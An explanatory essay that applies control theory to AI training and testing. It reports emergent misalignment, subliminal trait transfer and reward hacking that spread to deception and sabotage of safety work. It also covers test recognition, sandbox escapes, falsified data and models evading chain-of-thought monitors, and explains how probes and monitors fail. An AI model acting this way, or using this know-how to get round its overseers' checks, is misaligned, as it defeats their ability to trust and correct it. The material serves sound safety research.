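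During development, the controller is the training team and the controlled process is an AI model whose weights are still changing. The team starts from a safety constraint, such as that the AI model must not deceive its users. It translates the constraint into examples and rewards, and the objective can already go wrong here. The training run is the actuator. Afterwards, the team tests the result, revises its beliefs about the AI model, and either trains it again or hands it to the people who decide on release.

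The notation from the thermostat shows what the team has to predict. Let *x* be the weights before a training run and *u* the run itself, with its data and rewards. The training program calculates the new weights, *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*), and engineers wrote that program, so they know *f* in this narrow sense. But safety constraints concern behaviour. Let *B*(*x*) be everything an AI model with weights *x* would do, over all the inputs it might ever receive. The team needs to know

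*B*(*x*′) = *B*(*f*(*x*, *u*))

The developer can obtain *f*(*x*, *u*) by carrying out the training run. It can sample the model's behaviour, *B*, by giving the model an input and recording the answer, but it cannot try every input or read the remaining answers from the weights. When a developer misjudges the effect of training, the error is therefore about how the model's behaviour changes, and studying the training program more closely would not correct it.

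The team has an advantage over a flight crew because it can undo a training run. It can save the old weights, test the new ones and discard them if it does not like the result. Even a team that predicts training badly could work safely by trial and error, if its tests reliably expose bad results and the AI model cannot do damage before testing ends. A team depends more on finding out what the trained model is like when it predicts badly.

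The team's control actions can spoil its feedback, as if a thermostat's heater warmed the thermometer but not the room. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, discusses monitoring during training, including checks on the training tasks and data, attempts to find weaknesses in the monitoring, and the risk of contamination or "Goodharting". Goodharting, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, happens when a measure stops being informative once people use it as a target. If a team tests its AI model for dishonesty and then directly or indirectly trains it to do well on the same test, the score will improve whether or not the model has become more honest.

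AI models can also do part of the controller's work. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that it used the model heavily to write code and generate data. If such code or data is used to train a later model, the controlled process in one loop becomes part of the controller in the next. The training team then needs accurate beliefs about both models.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters for responsible AI, raises the question of whether STAMP needs to change for systems that developers specify inductively, through examples, instead of procedurally, through written steps. STAMP's control loop can accommodate these systems, since choosing examples and rewards is a control action, but checking the result is difficult. The investigators of Mars Polar Lander could compare the software's requirements with the system-level requirements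 and find the rule that engineers had left out. A training team cannot find gaps in a set of examples this way, because the examples do not state the right behaviour in situations they leave out.

### Risk reports as written process models

After an accident, investigators usually have to use memos and interviews to reconstruct what the controllers believed. Some AI developers publish some of their beliefs in advance. A system card accompanies a new AI model and describes its abilities, behaviour in tests and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer argues that one or more AI models pose a certain level of danger.

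Both kinds of document can be read as written process models. The chapter on sabotage by AI models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) follows this pattern closely. It identifies the threat, then the relevant AI models, and then their current abilities and behaviour. Several of its supporting claims are largely beliefs about dynamics, including what Anthropic expected from experience with earlier AI models, what training gives AI models an incentive to do, and how hard it is to produce a subtly misaligned one. Another claim, based on tests before release, concerns the AI models' state, including whether they have dangerous and coherent goals.

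In its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that it did not believe the AI model had dangerous coherent goals that would raise the risk of sabotage, or that it was deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. The second belief is about the sensor, and Barrett and colleagues include such beliefs in the process model. Anthropic cited alignment audits that look for dangerous goals, along with internal monitoring and security controls, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Because the rating covers the overall risk, a reader cannot tell from it how confident Anthropic was about the AI model's goals and how much it relied on its safeguards.

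METR (2026), a review by an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, agreed with the rating but considered several of the argument's subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That experience supports the belief, but it came after the decision to release the model and so could not have informed it.

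In a separate review, METR (2026) examined a different part of the February *Risk Report*, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its AI models automating research and development was very low. METR found significant problems with the rigour of the argument and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. A poorly supported belief may still be true, and STAMP classifies a process model as flawed only if it does not match reality. In practice, however, reviewers can only examine the support for a belief, and publishing the argument allows them to do so.

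The documents also show how a developer's beliefs change. In the April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the AI model had been willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed their actions. Anthropic did not think this made significantly harmful actions much more likely, and again rated the risk "very low", though higher than before. By August it had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic was also less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, because its best task-based tests had saturated. An AI model that gets nearly everything right on a test may be slightly or vastly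 better than the test requires.

A written process model can be detailed and still be wrong about something simple. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its AI models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. This error concerned the state of the safeguards rather than the state of the model, so Anthropic could have found it by checking which traffic passed through the filters, without knowing anything about the model's internals.

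## Predicting what training will do to a model

A team that starts a training run has some expectation of how the AI model will behave afterwards. If the model behaves differently, the team has made an error about dynamics. Companies rarely publish what they expected from a particular run, but since 2025 researchers have measured such errors more directly by training a model on a small set of known examples and comparing it with the original. In one case, they also asked colleagues beforehand which results would surprise them.

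Some effects of training are easy to predict. As developers make AI models larger and train them on more text, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, so they can train a few small models and extrapolate to a large one. They can also predict how well a model will do a particular task after fine-tuning, which is a further round of training on a comparatively small dataset. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) does this by combining statistics about the dataset with measurements from a short trial run. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on a small model from Alibaba Cloud, it consistently beat strong rival methods, including one that extrapolates from the early part of a run.

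Both kinds of forecast concern what the training is meant to improve. Safety constraints also cover what an AI model does in situations absent from the training data.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code containing a security hole that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests that were not in the training data.

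The fine-tuned model also changed in ways unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled many answers to each. They had GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, threw out the incoherent ones, and counted anything below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and one suggested a hitman to a user who had complained about her husband.

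To find out what in the data caused this, the team fine-tuned other copies of GPT-4o on altered datasets.

| Training data | Answers to the open questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | 20 per cent misaligned |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach a class | No similar misalignment |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No similar misalignment, though the model complies with harmful requests |
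| Number sequences from a model told to be "evil and misaligned" | Misaligned, most strongly when the question resembles the training data |
| Number sequences from a model with no instruction, or told to be helpful | Zero or almost zero misaligned |

The insecure code is the same in the first and third rows, so the code alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention in the examples matters. Slipping a security hole into a beginner's program looks malicious, but supplying one for a class does not. They call the effect emergent misalignment, partly because more capable models show it more. It was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

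These percentages depend on the questions and on the scoring. A commenter on the online post for *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), objected that the largest rates came from hand-picked questions or from questions that resembled the training data. The commenter wrote that on a cleaner test, Alibaba's Qwen models gave misaligned answers only about 4 to 6 per cent of the time. This criticism is fair for the insecure-code results, but Turner and colleagues reached 40 per cent in a small model that remained almost entirely coherent by training it on other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice. Even a 5 per cent rate would contradict the prediction of a training team that expected no change outside programming.

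### What researchers expected

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident, as Jan Betley explains in an account that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. The team had trained the insecure models for an earlier project on whether AI models can describe their own learned habits. When asked, the models rated their own alignment with human values as low, so the researchers checked whether the ratings were accurate.

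Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the result. According to Owain Evans, who supervised the project, respondents saw a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, including the real ones, and said how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The survey comes close to measuring the respondents' process models, because they gave their beliefs about what training does before they learned the answer.

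The measurement is rough, though. Evans calls it "a little survey" in the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and rating surprise is easier than making a forecast. Mowshowitz quotes one person who had predicted that changing some of an AI model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways, but gives him limited credit because that prediction fits almost any outcome. Betley and colleagues write in the supplement to their article that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had predicted this type of behaviour.

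If so, the whole field lacked this knowledge, just as the boiler-makers lacked theirs, so no one could have looked it up in a memo, as they could have with the Milstar constant.

AI developers' own models have surprised them in the same way. Developers train "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests, to find out what a model could do without safeguards. Evans says Anthropic discovered that some of its helpful-only models also had somewhat malicious tendencies of their own, which nobody intended. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a similar surprise at OpenAI, where researchers had not known that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised it.

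### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The insecure code was visibly bad, so a cautious team could have removed it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues reported an effect that filtering does not catch, which they called subliminal learning. It arises in distillation, a common way to build smaller and cheaper AI models, in which a student model learns from text that a teacher model has written.

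*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats too, although the data never mention them. In another version, the teacher preferred owls, and the team removed any sequence that might be associated with owls. According to 80,000 Hours, the student still preferred owls about 60 per cent of the time.

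The transfer is much stronger when both models were trained from the same original model. If GPT writes the numbers and a Llama model is trained on them, the Llama model does not pick up the preference. Evans takes this as evidence that the numbers have no hidden meaning, because companies train their models on similar text and both models should therefore recognise such a meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

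Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the role of the shared origin, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) reads as a claim about the student's first training step. Suppose that teacher and student both start with weights *x*₀, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount *a*. The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs on some unrelated inputs. Let *J* be a table of the rates at which each of these outputs changes with each weight. For small *a*, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *Ja*. If the student's loss is half the squared difference, its first step changes its weights by

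*b* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Ja*

where *η* is the step size and *J*ᵀ is the table with its rows and columns swapped. To check whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the products:

*a* · *b* = *η* |*Ja*|²

The result is a square times a positive number, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. Otherwise the student moves partly in the same direction as the teacher. If *a* was one small training step towards a trait, *b* also takes the student slightly towards that trait, whatever the inputs were about. The square appears because both models have the same *J*. If they had different starting weights, each would have its own *J*, and the result could be positive or negative.

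*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small experiment that shows the effect with handwritten digits and no language. A teacher network has one group of outputs for recognising digits and a second, "ghost" group with no task. Learning to recognise digits also changes the teacher's ghost outputs, because both groups depend on the same inner layers. A student network with the same starting weights then learns to copy only the ghost outputs, on images of random noise. The student becomes able to recognise digits without having seen one.

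The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that, in the digit experiment, the student's steps pointed weakly towards the teacher's trait throughout training, and that this contributed to the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three open language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Retraining all of the weights did not transfer the trait. LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small correction to the original weights without changing them, did transfer it, but only with an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent reached about the same loss but did not transfer the trait.

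The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, so although it is correct, it was a poor guide to what training would do. The outcome does not contradict the theorem, which gives the direction of a step but does not guarantee that the student will move far enough for anyone to notice. The original experiments mostly used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how it works, so outsiders cannot tell whether those results also depended on the training method. In IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, Cloud said, "We don't know exactly how it works."

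In STAMP's terms, subliminal learning shows that a team that chooses training data by reading it has a process model with a missing variable. The process model includes the content of the data but not their relation to the student's starting weights. The same list of numbers can be harmless to one AI model and change the preferences of another. According to Evans, Google DeepMind has described a related case in which some of its Gemini models refused to accept that the year was 2026. The habit passed to another Gemini model even after the team had filtered out examples of it. Since the two models did not share an ancestor, Evans thinks subtle meanings in the text carried the habit.

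### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues chose bad training data on purpose. Developers can also produce bad examples by accident, when they reward a model for finishing tasks and it finds a way to get the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a coding model may exploit a flaw in the program that grades its solutions.

In late 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else such a model learns, which Evans describes in his interview. They trained an AI model using something close to Anthropic's normal training for coding, with some tasks that it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. In one example, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be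 a helpful and harmless assistant. When the researchers used it for safety research on a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found a milder result when they trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, although it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A team that knew only one of these studies would wrongly predict the result of the other.

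*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the effect independently. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, but did not rise in models that never learned to cheat. The study also tested inoculation prompting, a remedy from the Anthropic research that adds a prompt during training presenting cheating as acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never cheated.

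This fits the third row of the table, where GPT-4o learned to write insecure code that the user had asked for. In both cases the bad act no longer implies a bad character. If that is the explanation, teaching the model beforehand that cheating is compatible with being aligned should also help. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested this, by training a model on artificial documents that made this claim. The model then expressed the belief far more often, even in debates and under hostile questioning, and judged its own cheating less harshly. But when it learned to cheat, the documents did not protect it from wider misalignment. So the explanation predicted the effect of the prompt but not of the documents.

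Inoculation may also work less well than the scores suggest. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the problem until something triggers it. Evans explains that models given inoculation prompts, extra training on good data or a large share of normal examples usually answer plain questions well, but misbehave again when the conversation resembles the original bad data. In one experiment, his team trained a model on mostly normal recipes, with a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish. The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

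### Explanations from inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and picked out the thousand or so that had increased most. Then they raised or lowered the activity of these features while the model answered questions.

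Ten features strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text when morally dubious characters are quoted. Raising its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and lowering it made the misaligned models behave better. Among the models the researchers examined, the change in this feature's activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned.

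In their explanation, the AI model first learns to imitate many kinds of character by training on a vast amount of human writing. If the fine-tuning data then contain bad advice, strengthening an unpleasant character lowers the loss because it makes that advice more probable. It also makes the character's opinions on power, crime and politics more probable. Wang and colleagues got the same effect when they trained reasoning models using only a score that favoured wrong answers. A score carries very little information, so they infer that the character was probably already in the model.

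The account is persuasive, but it was constructed after the result was known. It acknowledges that the misbehaviour was already known, easy to provoke and the product of a short training run. Evans also says that there is no full explanation yet. An AI model could have learned to write insecure code and stay helpful everywhere else, and he can only suggest that such an oddly specialised character is less probable given the text the model was trained on.

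Predicting something new is a better test of the explanation, and the record there is mixed. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data. The toxic-persona feature rose when only 5 per cent were bad, while the score on their misalignment test was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The rise in the feature was therefore an early sign of what more bad data would do. But the researchers could measure the feature only in a model they had already trained, so they could not use it to forecast the effect of a training run beforehand.

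If fine-tuning selects a character, harmless data that point to a bad character should be enough to make the model adopt it. Evans and colleagues tested this by training a model on about 90 innocuous facts that match Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music, leaving out his name and his politics. The model took on Hitler's identity and expressed his political views, though Evans admits that they adjusted the set-up to get it to work. They found a similar effect by accident when they trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. It began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention. The bird names affect only some models, and they do not know why.

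Other researchers doubt that the internal explanation is so stable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, much as Wang and colleagues had reported for GPT-4o, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly move the models between misaligned and aligned behaviour. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. These results make it risky to assume that another model has an equivalent of GPT-4o's toxic-persona feature, though they do not show that the feature is an illusion in GPT-4o.

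### Forecasts made before training

Several groups now try to predict these side effects before training. One method uses persona vectors, which Evans helped develop. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it acts out a trait, such as flattery, and while it acts out the opposite. The difference between the two gives a direction for the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to screen training data with this direction. A developer measures how far each example shifts the model's activity from its usual state along the direction, and flags the examples that shift it furthest. This can catch examples that a program reading the text would miss.

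Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that in an artificial dataset, the better a model had learned a task beforehand, the further misalignment spread from that task to others. The correlation was strong but based on only six tasks. Similarly, fine-tuning on insecure code has been found to have more effect on more capable models. If both findings hold generally, a team that tests a dataset on a small, weak model will underestimate its effect on a strong one.

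*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is the most direct attempt to improve a training team's beliefs about how training changes a model. An AI reads a dataset and estimates the probability that fine-tuning a given model on it would noticeably increase a particular failure, such as deception or flattery. Its forecasts were well above chance and beat those of a simple forecaster that could see how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data. The researchers say the forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data. The method also applies only to fine-tuning on written examples, not to the reward-based training that produced the cheating models.

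In the earlier notation, the team needs to know *B*(*f*(*x*, *u*)), the behaviour of the retrained model over all inputs. It can predict this fairly well for inputs that resemble the training data. For example, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, and Anthropic's model learned to pass the tests it was scored on. For other inputs, no one can yet say reliably which behaviours will change, by how much, or in which models. Unexpected changes can also be good. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) notes that training on particular positive traits can make an AI model better behaved across many tests.

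A forecast also has to name the right behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in what they do wrong, and that a low overall rate can hide a large change in one behaviour. Forecasting a probability for each failure avoids part of this problem, but only for failures that someone has thought to list. In January 2025, a team about to fine-tune a model on faulty code would have had little reason to ask whether the model would start praising Nazis.

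## Finding out what a trained model is like

A team that cannot predict the effect of a training run can still examine the resulting AI model by testing it, reading the reasoning it writes, and measuring the activity inside it. In STAMP's terms, these are all feedback, which should correct the team's errors about the model's state. A team that wrongly believes its model is honest will go on believing it unless some of the feedback differs from what an honest model would produce.

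### Two objectives that pass the same tests

A developer who wants truthful answers may end up with an AI model that says whatever its graders will accept. If the graders know the right answer to every test question, a model that aims for truth and one that aims for the graders' acceptance are equally likely to get a perfect score. The developer therefore can't tell from a perfect score which objective the model has, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

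Tests become informative if a model that pursues X′ would sometimes fail one. Let *p* be the probability that the developer gives to X′ before testing, and *m* the probability that such a model fails any one test. Assume for simplicity that a model pursuing X never fails and that the tests are independent of each other. After *n* tests without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of X′ as

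*P* = *p*(1 − *m*)ⁿ / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *m*)ⁿ]

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and the model passes 1,000 tests. If a model pursuing X′ would fail 1 per cent of tests, it would pass all 1,000 only about four times in 100,000. The developer's probability that the model is pursuing X′ therefore drops from 10 per cent to about 5 in a million.

Suppose such a model recognises 99.9 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. It can fail only in the other 0.1 per cent, again at a rate of 1 per cent, so *m* is 0.00001. It would have a 99 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and passing them would lower the developer's probability for X′ only to about 9.9 per cent.

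| What a model pursuing X′ does in tests | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Probability of X′ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 1 per cent of them | 0.004 per cent | About 5 in a million |
| Recognises half, and fails 1 per cent of the rest | 0.7 per cent | About 0.07 per cent |
| Recognises 99.9 per cent, and fails 1 per cent of the rest | 99 per cent | About 9.9 per cent |
| Behaves in every test as X requires | 100 per cent | 10 per cent |

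Tests lose this much of their value only if the model recognises nearly all of them. A model that recognises half of the 1,000 tests could still reveal itself in the other 500. The developer needs about 240 clean tests to bring the probability of X′ down to 1 per cent if the model recognises none of them, and about 240,000 if it recognises 99.9 per cent.

Real tests are less informative than this arithmetic implies. A thousand variations on one scenario are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than a single test. A model is also most likely to recognise the tests that matter most, because testers have to contrive situations in which X′ would give it a reason to misbehave.

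A clean record can be accurate and still mislead, as the autobrake's true reading of zero wheel speed did. If a developer's tests barely change the probability, its estimate stays close to the 10 per cent it began with. That starting figure can only come from beliefs about what training does to a model, and those beliefs are unreliable.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers usually measure it by looking for remarks about testing in the chain of thought, the reasoning that recent AI models write out before they answer. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published such measurements in September 2025 in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. In one experimental training run, the rate of such remarks rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. They also found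 causal evidence that recognition changes behaviour, since models acted covertly less often when they took a situation for a test than when they did not.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave figures for a much more capable model, some of them from a simulated deployment. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra write a new one while another AI simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of these runs, against 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work, which several models had done, the rate was 0.76 per cent.

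Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six artificial environments and found that its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test far more often. It did so in 41.1 per cent of samples, against 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same level of effort, and in 50.6 per cent at Astra's maximum effort. Simulations based on real work evidently arouse less suspicion than invented scenarios, so more realistic tests should help. OpenAI checked the realism of its simulation by showing GPT-5.6 Sol each simulated run alongside the real one and asking it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart. But Astra is a newer model and may notice flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol misses.

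Astra appeared to behave very well in Apollo's tests. In one environment, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the model so often recognised a test and the testing lasted only three days.

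By the earlier arithmetic, a recognition rate of 50.6 per cent would not by itself ruin a large set of tests. But that rate includes only the cases where the model wrote that it recognised a test. The calculation depends on the tests it did not recognise, and a reader of its reasoning cannot tell those from the tests it recognised without saying so. OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than its predecessor in simulated runs where neither model mentioned a test, but those runs may still include some where a model silently recognised one.

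Recognizing a test can also make an AI model look worse than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges that it had made very hard to solve by legitimate means. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes because it had spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the results are weak evidence of what it would do outside a test. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted on those parts.

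Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model recognises a test without saying so. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. It remarked on possible tests about 30 per cent more often than Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic attributed this more to changes in how often the model refused requests and how it worded refusals than to changes in its reasoning about tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

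Measures of the same property do not always agree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that the model mentioned tests more often than recent Claude models by one measure and less often by another. Anthropic trusted the first measure. It may have been right to, but a developer needs an independent reason to trust one measure over another when they conflict.

The problem continued into November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The same models did well in more than 1,800 scenarios set in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain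 an AI model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, down from 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The improvement may be real, but a model that had become better at spotting this kind of test could produce the same numbers.

### Written reasoning as feedback

Researchers can use chains of thought to catch cheating as well as to count remarks about tests. An AI model about to cheat often writes that it will, and a second AI model can read the text and raise an alarm. How well this works depends on what OpenAI calls monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from its input.

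In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'. Astra writes less of it, leaves out more of the evidence a monitor would need, and can do harder tasks without writing any reasoning. It also has more control over what it writes, and in tests it sometimes avoided detection when researchers told it to. But the researchers found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task requires inside text about something else, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

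Monitors perform better when they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI expects that highly destructive actions would usually be incriminating enough on their own. In subtler cases, such as when a model does badly on a safety test, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which the company pushed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

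It is not clear why Astra has greater control over its written reasoning. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes alarm among safety experts over Astra's looped design, in which the model passes its activity through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work before it writes a word. Several worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no one can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control. That control grew during training, alongside the ability to work without written reasoning.

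A less informative chain of thought also weakens the evidence from behavioural tests. Developers search the chain of thought for signs that a model has recognised a test, and they need to know how often this happens before they can trust a test that finds no problems. If the next model mentions tests less often, it may be recognising them less often, or it may just be writing down less of its reasoning. OpenAI treats tests in which a model reasons about its graders much like tests whose answers the model saw in training, but it can do this only when that reasoning appears in the chain of thought.

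AI models also do much of the reading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The Milstar engineers made a similar mistake when they checked a wrong number against a copy of itself. The paper also argues that monitors miss reasoning the model never writes, and that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It claims that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

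### How a probe works

An AI model may not write down what it is doing, so researchers also look for evidence in its internals. The model processes text in layers, each of which represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation vector. A probe is a small formula that uses this vector to estimate whether some property is present.

To build a probe for lying, researchers first collect texts in which they know the answer. Some contain lies that the model told on instruction, and the others contain honest statements. They run the model on every text and record *h* at a chosen layer. Then they fit a list of weights *v*, one for each number in *h*, and a constant *b*, so that

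*s* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*·*h* + *b*))

is close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest statements. The expression *v*·*h* means that each number is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. If *h* had only three entries, say 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights were 1, 0.5 and −2, the sum would be 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. With *b* at zero, the score *s* would be 0.62. The researchers choose a score above which the probe raises an alarm and try it on texts it has not seen. The AI model's own weights stay the same throughout.

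Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, built probes of this kind for Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, including one where the model concealed insider trading. When set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

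One reason for caution is that most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare. If a model gave a million answers and 100 were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Someone would have to check every alarm, or raise the threshold and miss more lies.

A probe may also learn the wrong thing. If every lie in the examples came from an instruction to lie, it may detect the instruction rather than the lie. It would then score perfectly on similar examples but miss a model that lies without being told to. This is the X and X′ problem again, with the probe in place of the model.

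### How a feature dictionary works

Researchers need labelled examples to train a probe, so they must already know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder produces a feature dictionary without labels. Wang and colleagues used this method to find the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o.

Researchers record *h* for an enormous amount of text. They then train a small network to rewrite each *h* as a list *f* of feature strengths, and to rebuild *h* from that list:

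*f* = max(0, *Eh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Df* + *d*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of numbers, and *c* and *d* are lists of constants. The maximum sets every negative entry to zero, so that a feature is either off or on to some degree. There are many more features than there are numbers in *h*, sometimes millions. Each column of *D* is the pattern of activity that belongs to one feature. Training makes the following quantity small:

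|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* · (sum of the entries of *f*)

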